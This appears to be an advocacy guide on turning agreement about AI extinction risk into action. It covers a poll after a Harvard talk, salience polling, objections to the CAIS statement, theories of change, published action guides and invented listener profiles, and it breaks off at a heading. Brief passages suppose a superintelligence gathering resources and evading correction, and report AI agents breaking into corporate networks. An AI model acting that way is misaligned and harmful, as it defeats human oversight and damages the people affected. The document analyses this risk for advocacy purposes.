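# Turning Agreement About AI Risk Into Action, and Why the Right Request Depends on the Listener

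## What audiences agree to when they accept the case for AI risk

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes very large harm, up to loss of human control or human extinction. Researchers, authors and some heads of AI companies argue in books, lectures and open letters that the possibility is real and that governments should act on it. When a lecture persuades much of its audience, the first question is often what to do. Advocates have no single good answer, because they disagree about what would help and because a nurse, a senator's aide and a machine-learning engineer can do very different things. An earlier difficulty is that people who say they agree may have agreed to different things, some of which do not lead to action.

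Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that clearly outperforms people at almost all mental work. Engineers train such a system rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they have no dependable way to verify what it will aim for in situations unlike its training. If it is more capable than its makers and aims at something they did not intend, it could gather resources, evade correction and leave people unable to take back control. If AI also speeds up AI research, there may be little time to notice the mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, make the starkest version of this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A milder claim has wider backing. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from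 AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science.

### Four meanings of agreement

A listener who says "I agree" may mean that advanced AI has a high enough chance of causing a catastrophe to worry about. Holding that belief doesn't commit the listener to doing anything.

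A person who gives AI risk priority ranks it above other problems that compete for the same attention, money and votes. Pollsters call an issue's place in this ranking its salience, and they measure it by making people choose between issues or by asking them to name the most important problems without a list. Someone can be very worried about AI and still rank it low because they worry more about problems such as rent.

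The next stage is intention, when a listener says they will do something, and the last is action, such as sending a letter or making a donation. People regularly fail to do what they say they will, which psychologists call the intention–behaviour gap.

People do not always move through plausibility, priority, intention and action in that order. A person may sign a petition because a friend asked, having barely thought about AI. Another may put the chance of catastrophe at 70% and do nothing for years. Evidence about one of the four is therefore a poor guide to the others, and most of the available evidence concerns plausibility.

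### What one talk changed

The most direct measurement of a talk's effect comes from a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares presented the argument of his book for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be better able to interpret human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares ran an anonymous phone poll before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Of roughly 180 people in the room, 129 answered the first round and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 people across both rounds.

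The poll had three main questions. Participants estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species, choosing one of seven bands from "under 5%" to "above 95%". They then rated their confidence in that estimate on a five-point scale, and said how much they agreed with the CAIS statement in its original wording.

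The median probability moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The average rose by less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, counting each answer as the middle of its band. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and six moved down. The share who felt "very" or "completely" confident grew from 17% to 28%. Agreement with the CAIS statement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%.

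The movement was concentrated among people who were new to the subject:

| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

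The bottom row is based on two people who lowered their estimates, so it is weak evidence. The top row is more interesting, and it fits speakers' reports of newcomers who are persuaded within an hour. But fifteen people is a small group, and these newcomers were not neutral to begin with. Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity and the estimates people gave beforehand, so even those who knew little about the topic started with figures much like everyone else's.

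Before Soares spoke, 93% of this audience already agreed with the CAIS sentence. When a student association put the same sentence to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed. People who spend an evening at a talk about extinction don't represent any wider group. When 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar probability question in 2023, their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The Harvard version also told participants to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. This probably pushed answers up, and it changes what they mean, because a participant could answer 70% and still expect governments to step in and prevent the disaster.

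The design has other weaknesses. There was no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the shift came from the argument and how much from answering the same question twice in an hour, with the speaker's view fresh in mind. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have raised the second set of answers, though anonymity should have reduced it. Forty people answered only the first round, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or lose interest, the matched group would look more persuadable than the whole audience was. Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and Kestin moderated the conversation. Their involvement doesn't make the numbers wrong, but a replication by someone without a stake would be stronger evidence than a second run by the same pair. Polling ended that evening, so it is unknown whether the newcomers still held their higher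 estimates in April.

For an advocate who wants action, the larger problem is that the poll measured only opinions. The probability question concerns how plausible the risk is. The CAIS statement uses the word "priority", but a respondent can call AI a global priority and say the same of ten other problems. Nobody asked participants what they intended to do or checked what they did, so the 96% figure shows only that people endorsed a statement.

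### Widely feared, seldom ranked first

National polls show the same gap between finding AI risk plausible and making it a priority, among people who never chose to attend a lecture. In an early October 2026 poll of 3,526 registered American voters, 62% said that AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, as Reuters reported in *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. In another poll that month, covered by the Los Angeles Times in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *What the UK public thinks about AI* reports similar opinion in Britain, where 69% of 2,774 adults surveyed in December 2025 were concerned about the future of AI and 19% were excited.

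AI seems less important to voters when they rate it alongside other issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports how voters rated sixteen issues before the November congressional elections. About 44% called AI very important to their vote, which put it eleventh, compared with 84% for the economy, 73% for the future of democracy and 68% for healthcare. Respondents could call as many issues very important as they liked, so they could give AI that rating without choosing it over another issue.

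In the AP Voter Poll, a survey of roughly 100,000 people who voted in those elections, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves about three in ten for every other issue. About six in ten voters thought AI would do more to hurt society than to help it, yet only about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote, as Boston 25 News reported in *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). Even if everyone in that quarter expected AI to do harm, more than half of the voters who expected harm did not treat it as crucial.

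Voters' stated intentions looked far stronger a month earlier. In a Quinnipiac University poll, nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to back a candidate who supports stricter guardrails on AI development, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). The two results are compatible because Quinnipiac's respondents were judging an imaginary candidate on AI alone, whereas real candidates also have a party, a record and positions on other issues, such as grocery prices. An advocate who presents the Quinnipiac figure to a legislator as a forecast of votes will be overstating it.

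AI agents broke into corporate computer networks during the summer of 2026, and the incidents received heavy coverage, but whether they made the issue more salient remains a guess. Belief in the danger seems not to have changed much. In October, 62% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Attitudes toward AI have soured over a longer period. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* shows the share of Americans who say AI makes them angry rising from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. TechSpot reports that 52% of American adults are now more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and Gallup found in 2026 that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement. None of these polls measures how people rank AI against other issues. Pew compares several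 issues with their standing before the 2022 elections, but AI is not among them.

Eleventh place is also better than it sounds, because AI ranks close to abortion (46%), gun policy (45%), the size of the federal government (43%) and climate and the environment (41%) on Pew Research Center's list, and several of these issues have large, well-funded movements. The figure for AI was 54% among supporters of Democratic candidates and 34% among supporters of Republican candidates.

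AI ranks higher still when people are asked about a longer period. *AI becomes a top global concern* (Zhang and Johnson) reports a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration and energy security. GZERO Media (2026) lists loss of human control among the most common fears in the same poll, along with lost jobs and misuse. These respondents could name several concerns and were looking ahead, which probably explains much of the difference from the American election polls. Many people seem to regard AI as one of the main problems of the near future but still vote on more immediate concerns.

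Voters who express concern about "AI", or call it very important, may also be thinking of their electricity bills or jobs rather than AI risk. Sixty-one per cent of voters told Pew Research Center that they dislike political leaders who support building data centres near them, and 8% like such leaders. In the poll that Reuters reported, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62% thought it might escape control. *What the UK public thinks about AI* measures separately how much people fear an outcome and how likely they think it is. Loss of privacy and the replacement of low-paid jobs scored high on both. Biological weapons and AI control of nuclear weapons frightened people but seemed less likely to them. In many polls, people are asked to agree only that something *could* happen, which is the weakest form of plausibility.

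Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota interviewed for the Los Angeles Times story, said his main worry about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He also brought up the *Terminator* films unprompted, then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He allows that the danger may be real, but he puts another harm first and has no plan because he sees nothing he can do.

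#### A disputed figure

Advocates have encountered two contradictory accounts of how fear of losing control of AI has changed, both attributed to the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI. A forum post says it fell from 67% to 36%. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), whose two lead authors work at Seismic, reports that such concern has held steady at around 60% across various polls. The foundation's own survey, announced in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), covered more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, but it was conducted only once, in June 2025, so it cannot show a fall. The 67% and 36% figures may come from different questions or different groups of respondents, though that is conjecture. The Reuters/Ipsos results independently support the steady figure, since the same polling organisation got roughly the same answer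 fourteen months apart. Advocates should not repeat the claim of a collapse unless someone produces two rounds of the same question that show a drop.

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, which gives them a reason to stress the gap between concern and mobilisation. Their figures on behaviour are still useful, because opinion polls contain so little about it. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the CAIS statement and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Searching for two words takes very little effort, but hardly anyone did it for most of that period.

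### Why some people reject the case

A sizeable minority does not accept even the mild version of the argument. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement and 26% disagreed, while a July 2023 poll of 1,001 voters put agreement at 70%. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a later survey in which Rethink Priorities gave the statement to a new sample, asked people to explain their answers and sorted the objectors' comments by theme. In that sample 31.2% disagreed, and the percentages below are shares of that group.

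The most common objection, at 36%, was that other problems matter more. Climate change came up often, and many people objected to the comparison with nuclear war. Younger objectors gave this reason more often than older ones (43.3% against 27.8%). Several people who raised this objection also said that AI worried them, and Rethink Priorities points out that such people might still support action to reduce the risk. A speaker who responds with more evidence that AI is dangerous may be arguing for something these listeners already accept.

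Other objectors did dispute the plausibility of the risk, with 23.4% saying that AI would not cause extinction. Part of this group still feared other harms, such as governments using AI against their own citizens. Another 8.8% said AI posed no threat because people would always control it, and one respondent could not see why anyone would be unable to shut the computer off. A further 5% thought AI could not do serious harm, often reasoning that it has no consciousness or emotions. Only 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction, which may surprise advocates who expect that reply.

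The objection that AI is not a threat yet, which 21.6% raised, falls between these positions. Many of them reasoned that because AI is not a threat today, nobody needs to worry today. This reasoning leaves out how long preparation takes. Someone who accepts that AI may become dangerous in twenty years can still conclude that work should start now if the remedy takes thirty.

The comments date from 2023, when one respondent cited a phone assistant's failure to take dictation as evidence that AI was too limited to matter. News of AI agents breaking into company networks has probably weakened that claim, along with the claim that AI is under control. The election polls suggest it has had less effect on the claim that other problems come first. AI's benefits were a separate theme, at 8.8%. Respondents who raised them often didn't deny the danger, and some wanted AI both controlled and used.

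### Three questions to ask in the room

A speaker can find out in a few minutes which kind of agreement an audience has reached. Slips of paper or an anonymous phone poll will get more honest answers than a show of hands, because people who have just applauded an argument may be reluctant to doubt it in public. The following questions are meant to cover what opinion polls mostly leave out, but nobody has tested them as a set.

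A speaker can ask listeners to write on a slip of paper their answer to the question "What is your strongest doubt about what you have just heard?" A listener who writes that people can always switch the machine off, or that extinction is absurd, does not yet find the danger plausible. The speaker should address that doubt before making any request that depends on accepting the case. A listener who writes "not yet" needs an explanation of why preparation has to begin early. One who writes "other things are more urgent" may well accept the danger, so the speaker should move on to discussing its priority. A blank slip is ambiguous because the listener may be either convinced or tired.

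A speaker can ask listeners, "Which cause that you now give time, money or a vote to would you set aside for this one?" Answering requires a trade-off that agreeing with the CAIS statement does not. Most people will probably answer "none", which doesn't mean the talk failed. The speaker can then ask them for something that fits beside their existing commitments, such as a single letter or a step that also serves a cause they already rank high. Someone who names a cause they would give up has made AI risk a priority, at least for the moment, and the speaker can ask them for sustained work.

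A speaker can ask a listener who accepts the case for AI risk, "What have you already done about it?" The question is about the past because promises are easy to make at the end of a good talk. A listener who has written to a representative, given money or changed jobs can say how it went and may be ready for something harder. A listener may have done nothing for at least three reasons, which call for different replies. They may have learned of the problem an hour ago. They may have known for years without anyone asking them to do a particular thing. Or they may believe, like Theusch, that nothing they could do would matter, in which case the speaker needs to learn what this person's job, skills, money and political system allow them to do before suggesting anything.

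## Why there is no general answer, and how to find out what a listener can do

Theusch is right that he, like almost everyone, cannot control AI, if control means deciding what AI companies build or can legally build. The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, estimates in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that the beliefs of roughly 100 to 1,000 people will decide how hard governments try to reduce the danger. That figure is a guess by someone who briefs such people for a living. Even if it is ten times too low, almost everyone who hears a talk on AI risk falls outside the group.

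People outside it can still have an effect, but only through others. A constituent, meaning someone who lives in the area an elected representative serves, writes a letter. A member of staff mentions it to the representative, who may then press a minister or vote differently. Any of these steps can fail, and the number of steps depends on the listener. A minister's adviser needs one conversation, whereas Theusch needs several other people to act after him.

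Many causes offer a habit that helps a little even if nobody else joins in. A household that burns less gas emits less carbon dioxide, whatever its neighbours do. AI risk has no clear equivalent. Refusing to use AI is the obvious candidate, but *So where's this AI thing going* (2026), written by someone who works on making AI systems aim for what people intend, sees "zero chance" of boycotting the technology out of existence. It recommends paying about $20 a month for a good chatbot, because using one shows people how capable AI has become. A commenter objected to giving the companies money and thought chatbots were a poor way to learn about the subject. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, tells readers of his newsletter not to worry about using AI for everyday writing, coding or search, but objects to work that makes AI more powerful and to investing in AI companies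 that might otherwise run short of money.

None of them has data, but the arithmetic supports the sceptics of boycotts. One subscription brings a company $240 a year, too little to alter its plans. A boycott publicly announced by hundreds of thousands of participants might matter as a political signal, but organising one is a campaign rather than a habit. *So where's this AI thing going* also raises the concern that people who avoid chatbots will feel they have done their part, like people who recycle meticulously and do nothing else for the environment. If so, a speaker who suggests a habit because it is easy may make the listener less willing to do something harder.

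Listeners also differ in leverage, which is how much their position and resources let them change an important decision. An hour's work by the person who drafts a minister's briefing may do more than a year of weekends at a street stall. But job titles are only a rough guide to leverage. *What you can do about AI 2027* (2025), a guide by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, points out that a high-school student founded the advocacy group Encode.

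### Four theories of change

A theory of change is an account of how an action leads to a safer outcome. Advocates with different theories ask the same person for different things.

Some people want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. ControlAI campaigns for a prohibition, so its *How You Can Help* mainly asks people to contact lawmakers. The organisers of a planned demonstration in Washington want an international treaty. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, explains that they believe a superintelligence built anywhere with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so a ban in one country would not be enough. AI Futures Project's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents a road map rather than a prediction. The plan depends on the United States and China agreeing to slow AI development, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the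 project, discusses how they might do so in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A listener who thinks the two countries will never agree has little reason to march for a treaty.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, has tried to estimate how much an international agreement could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. According to the head of CeSIA, Greenblatt put the risk at about 45% if the world tries roughly as hard as it does now, and at about 7% under a strong agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. Greenblatt has since estimated a smaller reduction. His figures are one researcher's judgement about what whole governments might do, so they can't be used to estimate what one letter contributes.

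Other advocates would let development continue under safety rules. AI Futures Project wants companies to publish safety cases, which are detailed arguments that a system will not cause a catastrophe, and to hold back systems whose cases are weak. Supporters of rules can point out that companies have yet to adopt many measures already used elsewhere in the industry. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic, and calculated that a company copying each rival's best practice would score 59%, according to CeSIA's head. A law could therefore achieve a good deal without new research, though 59% is still far from full marks. The policy writer Dean Ball objects that early rules may lock in the wrong approach. His view depends partly on his belief that a catastrophe is less likely than most advocates think, which makes the harm from a bad law matter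 more by comparison.

People who think the main thing lacking is knowledge see technical research as the answer. AI Futures Project directs them to training programmes such as MATS and encourages them to apply even though the programmes are selective. PauseAI, a grassroots group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, gives nearly the opposite advice. Its guide *Take action* advises newcomers to alignment research, which aims to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, to consider switching to advocacy unless they are extremely skilled or have a significant new idea. PauseAI's reason is that, without a pause, a beginner has no time to become useful. That can't be the whole disagreement, because the forecasters at AI Futures Project also expected human-level AI within years, with median dates from 2028 to 2032, and still recommended research. A mathematics graduate choosing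 between the two has to judge how quickly a new researcher can contribute and whether a campaign could succeed sooner.

A fourth approach is to prepare society for accidents and misuse. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* argues that governments should plan for AI-related crises, such as more frequent and severe cyberattacks on national infrastructure, whatever they think of extreme risks. A hospital manager who finds talk of extinction absurd can support this. But a plan to keep a hospital open during a cyberattack would do little against a superintelligence that nobody could stop, so someone who fears that outcome may see preparation as secondary.

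People can hold several of these theories at once. The head of CeSIA, for example, values political pressure partly because it gives technical work more time. But anyone with one free evening has to choose, and their theory of change determines which choice looks sensible.

### What published guides offer, and to whom

The simplest guides ask nearly everyone to do the same thing. *Take Action*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in about October 2024, asks most readers to start conversations about extinction risk and learn more about it themselves. MIRI reasons that leaders respond to constituents and that public awareness has to come before strong policy. It prefers conversations that reach many people, so a podcast with hundreds of listeners may be a better use of time than a private chat. Almost anyone can talk to a colleague, but the advice works best for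 readers who can explain the argument and know people willing to hear it. It also postpones the problem of turning agreement into action, because a colleague who is persuaded will then ask what to do.

Richard Ngo, who writes about AI safety, has raised a more serious objection to spreading awareness without concrete proposals. He argues that alarmed people may do something harmful, such as founding another competing AI company. CeSIA's head partly accepts this but replies that advocates now have clear requests to make. By August 2026, MIRI was asking readers to urge their representatives to push for an international pause, and to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 other people pledged too. Both requests suit Americans best. Someone in Nairobi could write to a Kenyan member of parliament about a pause, but Kenya hosts none of the leading AI companies, and they would have to fly to another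 continent to join the march.

Location matters just as much to anyone using the other online tools. The form in the Center for AI Safety's *Take Action on AI* finds a user's federal and state representatives, so it works only for residents of the United States. ControlAI's *How to Help* has separate versions for different countries. The American version has an automated form for contacting senators, and the British version finds the reader's member of parliament (MP). Readers elsewhere get an email template in English and a generic policy brief, and have to do more of the work themselves. These tools don't help people whose governments ignore letters, and using them could be dangerous where governments punish critics.

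PauseAI covers the widest range of readers. Its older list has separate entries for politicians, lawyers, people who work in AI and people who are good at convincing others. Lawyers can draft policy, for instance, and politicians can call the heads of AI companies to hearings. A reworked version, PauseAI's *Get Involved* (2026), also sorts actions by the time they take. Someone with five minutes can sign petitions, someone with an hour can write to a representative, and someone who wants to "go all in" can start a local chapter or apply for a stipend. Sorting by time is convenient for readers but a poor guide to how much they can achieve, since five minutes of a minister's time could do more than a week of most people's. Because PauseAI assumes the reader wants a pause, it has less to offer a lawyer who wants stricter testing but thinks a pause is unworkable.

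In Clearer Thinking's *Concrete actions anyone can take to help improve AI safety* (2024), podcast host Spencer Greenberg asks Kat Woods, who runs the AI safety charity Nonlinear, what an individual can do. She recommends donating, liking and sharing posts about AI risk, volunteering with PauseAI, and writing to or calling representatives, which she has heard can take three minutes. Her answer suits someone with a little money, a social media account and a responsive legislature. She mentions that some people can influence corporations but doesn't say what they should do. She also doesn't rank the options, so a listener with one free hour has to guess whether to share posts or make phone calls.

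Mowshowitz mostly answers a different question, how to live while worrying about AI. He advises readers to keep saving, to avoid large debts other than a mortgage, and to have children if they want them. He argues that a normal future may still arrive, and that people who exhaust or bankrupt themselves will be no use if someone later offers them a chance to influence what happens. This is valuable advice for a listener who is about to spend their retirement savings. But it assumes that the reader has savings and career choices to protect, and it gives little help to a calm person who has a free evening and wants a task.

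Someone may be exactly the reader a guide is written for and still hesitate to act. *Possible mistake EAs are making* is by someone who accepts that legislation matters but is more comfortable with documents than with people, and fears accidentally making things worse. A specific campaign by PauseAI's British branch made taking part seem manageable. Giving a listener like this another list of twenty options could make them less likely to act.

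### Questions for the listener

A speaker can replace the list with a short conversation. The order of the questions below is based on judgement, not on any trial. It starts with facts that people give easily and that rule out many requests at once, and leaves money, risk and politics until the listener has some reason to trust the speaker.

| Order | Question | What the answer can rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
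| 1 | Where do you live, and where can you vote? | Tools and campaigns for other countries; open criticism of the government where that is dangerous |
| 2 | What work do you do? | Activities that an employer or professional code forbids; jobs that would need years of retraining |
| 3 | Who would take your call? | Requests that depend on access the listener doesn't have |
| 4 | How many hours and how much money could you spare each month? | Anything that costs more |
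| 5 | What would you be willing to risk? | Public dissent, resignation or protest beyond that limit |
| 6 | Which policy do you think would help? | Requests that serve a policy the listener rejects |

The first question has two parts because residence and voting rights can differ. An immigrant who cannot vote is still a constituent and can still ask a representative for a meeting, although the representative has less to gain from granting it. Checking what the representative has already said also helps. CeSIA's head counts 40 members of the US Congress, about 7% of the total, who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. A constituent of one of the 40 can skip introducing the issue and ask for something specific.

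"Who would take your call?" works better than "Whom can you influence?", because most people answer "nobody" to the second question. The first may remind them of a former classmate who edits a newspaper, or the treasurer of their professional association. ControlAI's *Ways to take action* recommends approaching professional associations and academic institutions, and an existing member will usually get a hearing sooner than a stranger.

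A speaker can check an offer of time by asking how many hours the listener gave to any cause last month. Someone who offers ten hours a week but gave none last month should start with a one-hour task.

The listener's answer to the question about risk limits how much the speaker should request. Listeners may have a professional licence, a visa or a family's only income to lose, and they may not mention it until someone asks. A listener who would risk everything needs a different kind of care, because being willing to go to prison for an action doesn't make it useful. AI Futures Project tells readers not to do anything that seems very bad by common-sense ethics, however urgent the situation, and MIRI warns that unethical or manipulative conduct is more likely to backfire than to help.

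The speaker should ask newcomers about policy last, because they rarely have a view and may freeze if asked to choose between a treaty and an audit law. They can begin with a request that fits several views on policy, such as asking their representative what the government would do if a company lost control of an AI system. With people who already follow the subject, the speaker should ask about policy first, because an economist who thinks a pause would be a disaster will not lobby for one, even if she has access to many senators.

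### Estimating what a request is worth

The questions usually leave more than one possible request. A simple calculation helps to compare them:

value of a request = (chance that the listener does it × effect if done) − cost to the listener

Suppose an advocate is speaking to 100 people and can ask them either to sign a petition or to meet a representative's staff. The numbers here are invented. Thirty people would sign, and each signature has 1 unit of effect. Only three would go to a meeting, but each meeting has 20 units of effect.

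| Request | People who do it | Effect of each | Total effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign a petition | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Meet staff, if a meeting is worth 20 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| Meet staff, if a meeting is worth 8 | 3 | 8 | 24 |

Asking for a meeting and asking for a signature produce equal value when a meeting is worth 10 units, because three meetings then produce the same 30 units as thirty signatures. If a meeting is worth 20 units, asking for one produces twice as much as the petition, even though 97 people ignore the request, and if it is worth 8 units, asking for one produces less.

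The effect a meeting needs to match the petition also depends on how much time and effort each takes. Suppose we subtract 0.1 units for each person who signs, and 4 for each person who prepares for a meeting and takes an afternoon off work. The petition is then worth 27 units. The three meetings are worth 48 if each has an effect of 20, and 12 if each has an effect of 8. A meeting would need an effect of 13 to match the petition.

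If the questions identify the three people who would go to a meeting, however, the advocate can ask them to do that and ask everyone else to sign. Even if all three would otherwise have signed, 27 signatures remain. Before subtracting the time and effort involved, the total is 87 units if a meeting is worth 20 and 51 if it is worth 8, which beats a single request in both cases. Finding out who can do what therefore makes the best choice depend less on the value of a meeting, which the advocate doesn't know. The gain disappears if listeners are offered both requests and all choose the easier one, which is a reason to give each listener only one.

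The chance of completion is the easiest of the three terms to estimate, because an advocate can count how many people did what they were asked. Listeners can say roughly what they would give up by spending an afternoon on a request, though putting that in the same units as the effect takes some guesswork. The effect is the hardest to estimate, because nobody can run history twice, once with a meeting and once without, and see whether a catastrophe follows. Even a law that passes has many causes, and the staff who held the meeting may not know whether it changed anything.

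Researchers can measure intermediate results, such as changes in attitude. CeSIA's head cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a small amount. To estimate how such a shift affects the risk of catastrophe, researchers would also need to know how attitudes change votes, how votes change laws and how laws change what AI companies do. "There is no h-index for minds changed," according to the CeSIA essay, which is referring to a score based on how often a scientist's papers are cited. Most advocacy groups have not measured even the attitudes of the people they meet.

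The effect of an action also depends on what other people do. If pledges for MIRI's march stop at 90,000, short of the threshold, the march won't happen and the pledges will have done little more than show interest. If they reach the threshold, each one will have helped make the march possible. A letter may have the most effect when it is the first an office receives on a subject, or when it is one of hundreds in a week, and the sender can't tell which it will be.

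Sometimes it is unclear whether a request would do good or harm. MIRI supports some alignment research but worries that such work often overlaps with research that makes AI more powerful. Mowshowitz warns that people who go into AI to help usually end up working on its capabilities. An advocate estimating the effect of such a request should include negative values in the range.

The advocate can run the calculation twice, with the lowest and highest effects that seem believable. If the meeting ranks first both times, the advocate can recommend it without settling on a number. If the order changes, the listener's preference is a reasonable way to choose, since people are more likely to finish something they chose.

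### Five listeners

The following people are invented, and different answers would change the advice.

A nurse in Leeds works shifts and can spare two hours a month but no money. American tools are useless to her, and she doesn't want to speak publicly in a way that might involve her employer. She has no opinion about treaties. At first she says nobody important would take her call, but then she remembers that she knows the secretary of her union branch. The speaker can ask her to email her MP this week and, once she has done that, to ask the secretary for ten minutes at a branch meeting. Her job is unrelated to AI, but that need not stop her. A PauseAI volunteer whose job is also unrelated to AI wrote, in a comment on AI Futures Project's guide, that a representative's office credited the volunteer's repeated calls and emails with raising its awareness of AI risk.

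A software engineer lives in Berlin but holds an Indian passport, so he can't vote in German national elections. He secures payment systems for a bank, has enough savings to last six months and would accept lower pay. He can't decide between a ban and technical research. Information security may suit him because supporters of both approaches value it. MIRI wants AI companies to improve their security because keeping dangerous systems from leaking would give governments more time to arrange a shutdown. AI Futures Project recommends better security for a similar reason. But PauseAI tells people not to work for AI companies, which hold many of the systems that need protecting. Before giving up his salary, he can start by asking people who do this work, inside and outside the companies, whether his experience would transfer.

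A legislator's aide has little money and no wish to attend protests, but her employer sits on a committee that oversees technology. Asking her to sign a petition would waste her position. ControlAI tells its supporters that a representative's key staff, such as this aide, are often more accessible and influential than other contacts. The speaker should ask her which policies she thinks would help and which her employer could defend in public. She favours a ban, but proposing one would damage her credibility in the office. Crisis preparedness is easier to defend, so she could draft a hearing question about what the government would do if AI agents shut down a hospital network, and raise stronger measures later if the answer is poor.

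When the listener tests models at an AI company, the speaker should ask early what they would risk by acting. This employee is in San Francisco on a work visa, and losing the job could mean leaving the country. That rules out a public resignation for now, whatever effect it might have. PauseAI advises against working for AI companies, which this employee can't safely act on yet, but it also suggests talking to management, encouraging anonymous reporting and holding a seminar on AI safety. AI Futures Project encourages people inside AI companies to push their employers toward greater openness and stronger safety cases. The speaker should tell the employee that advocates disagree about whether people in this position should stay. The employee should get a lawyer's advice before doing anything that involves confidential information.

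A retired donor can give $20,000 a year, and where he should give it depends more on his theory of change than on where he lives. He will want to fund campaigners if he believes in a treaty, or researchers if he trusts technical solutions. MIRI, PauseAI and AI Futures Project all invite donations to themselves, and Woods recommends a funding network that she runs alongside other groups. They are open about this, but he should also get advice from someone who doesn't stand to gain. Woods also suggests giving through experts who pass the money on to technical projects, which leaves him to judge the expert instead of each project. AI Futures Project says it may advise people considering gifts of more than $200,000, so he would have to look elsewhere for advice. Unlike the other four, he also has free weekdays, so he could offer time as well as money.

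Any of these listeners might reasonably do little for now. A request does more harm than good when the burden on the listener outweighs its likely effect, and illness, debt or a new baby can make even a small task a heavy burden. Listeners may also hold back because it is uncertain what helps. Holden Karnofsky, who had directed large charitable grants, ended a 2021 series on the importance of this century without the usual call to action because he thought it unclear which actions would help and which would do harm. In *Call to Vigilance*, he asked readers to take whatever steps seemed reliably good and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act later. *You will be OK* suggests that people live day to day on the assumption that they will be OK, even though worse outcomes are possible.

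Someone who expects superintelligence soon loses more by waiting. Karnofsky gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060, which left many years to become useful. CeSIA's head thinks a catastrophe may be only a few years away and that the moment to act is "now or potentially never". AI Futures Project had similarly short forecasts in 2025, yet it still told people who couldn't contribute immediately to prepare in case AI arrived later. A listener who chooses to wait can keep the option open with little effort. If the nurse has a newborn at home, she can leave an email address and say which month she would like the speaker to contact her again.

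## Requests for members of the public

Most people who accept the case for AI risk hold no office, have no relevant skill and can't give a large sum of money. They can sign a letter, contact or visit a representative, talk to people they know, join a group, march and vote. The table lists these requests roughly from least to most demanding. Voting is quick but comes last because voting on AI means letting that issue outweigh everything else a candidate stands for. The times are rough estimates, except for the one to three minutes listed for ControlAI's contact form, which is ControlAI's own figure.

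| Request | Time | A poor choice for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign an open letter or petition | A minute or two | Someone who would count it as their whole contribution |
| Write to or call a representative | One to three minutes with a form, about 20 for a personal letter | Someone who would send the same text every week |
| Meet the representative or their staff | 30 minutes, plus preparation and travel | Someone who can't take time off on a weekday |
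| Talk to acquaintances | Ten minutes at a time | Someone whose friends already dread the subject |
| Join a local group | A few hours a month, every month | People with unpredictable shifts or caring duties |
| March or protest | Most of a day | People on visas, or whose employer could punish them |
| Vote on the issue | An hour or two to compare candidates | People who rank another issue higher, or who can't vote |

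### Signatures

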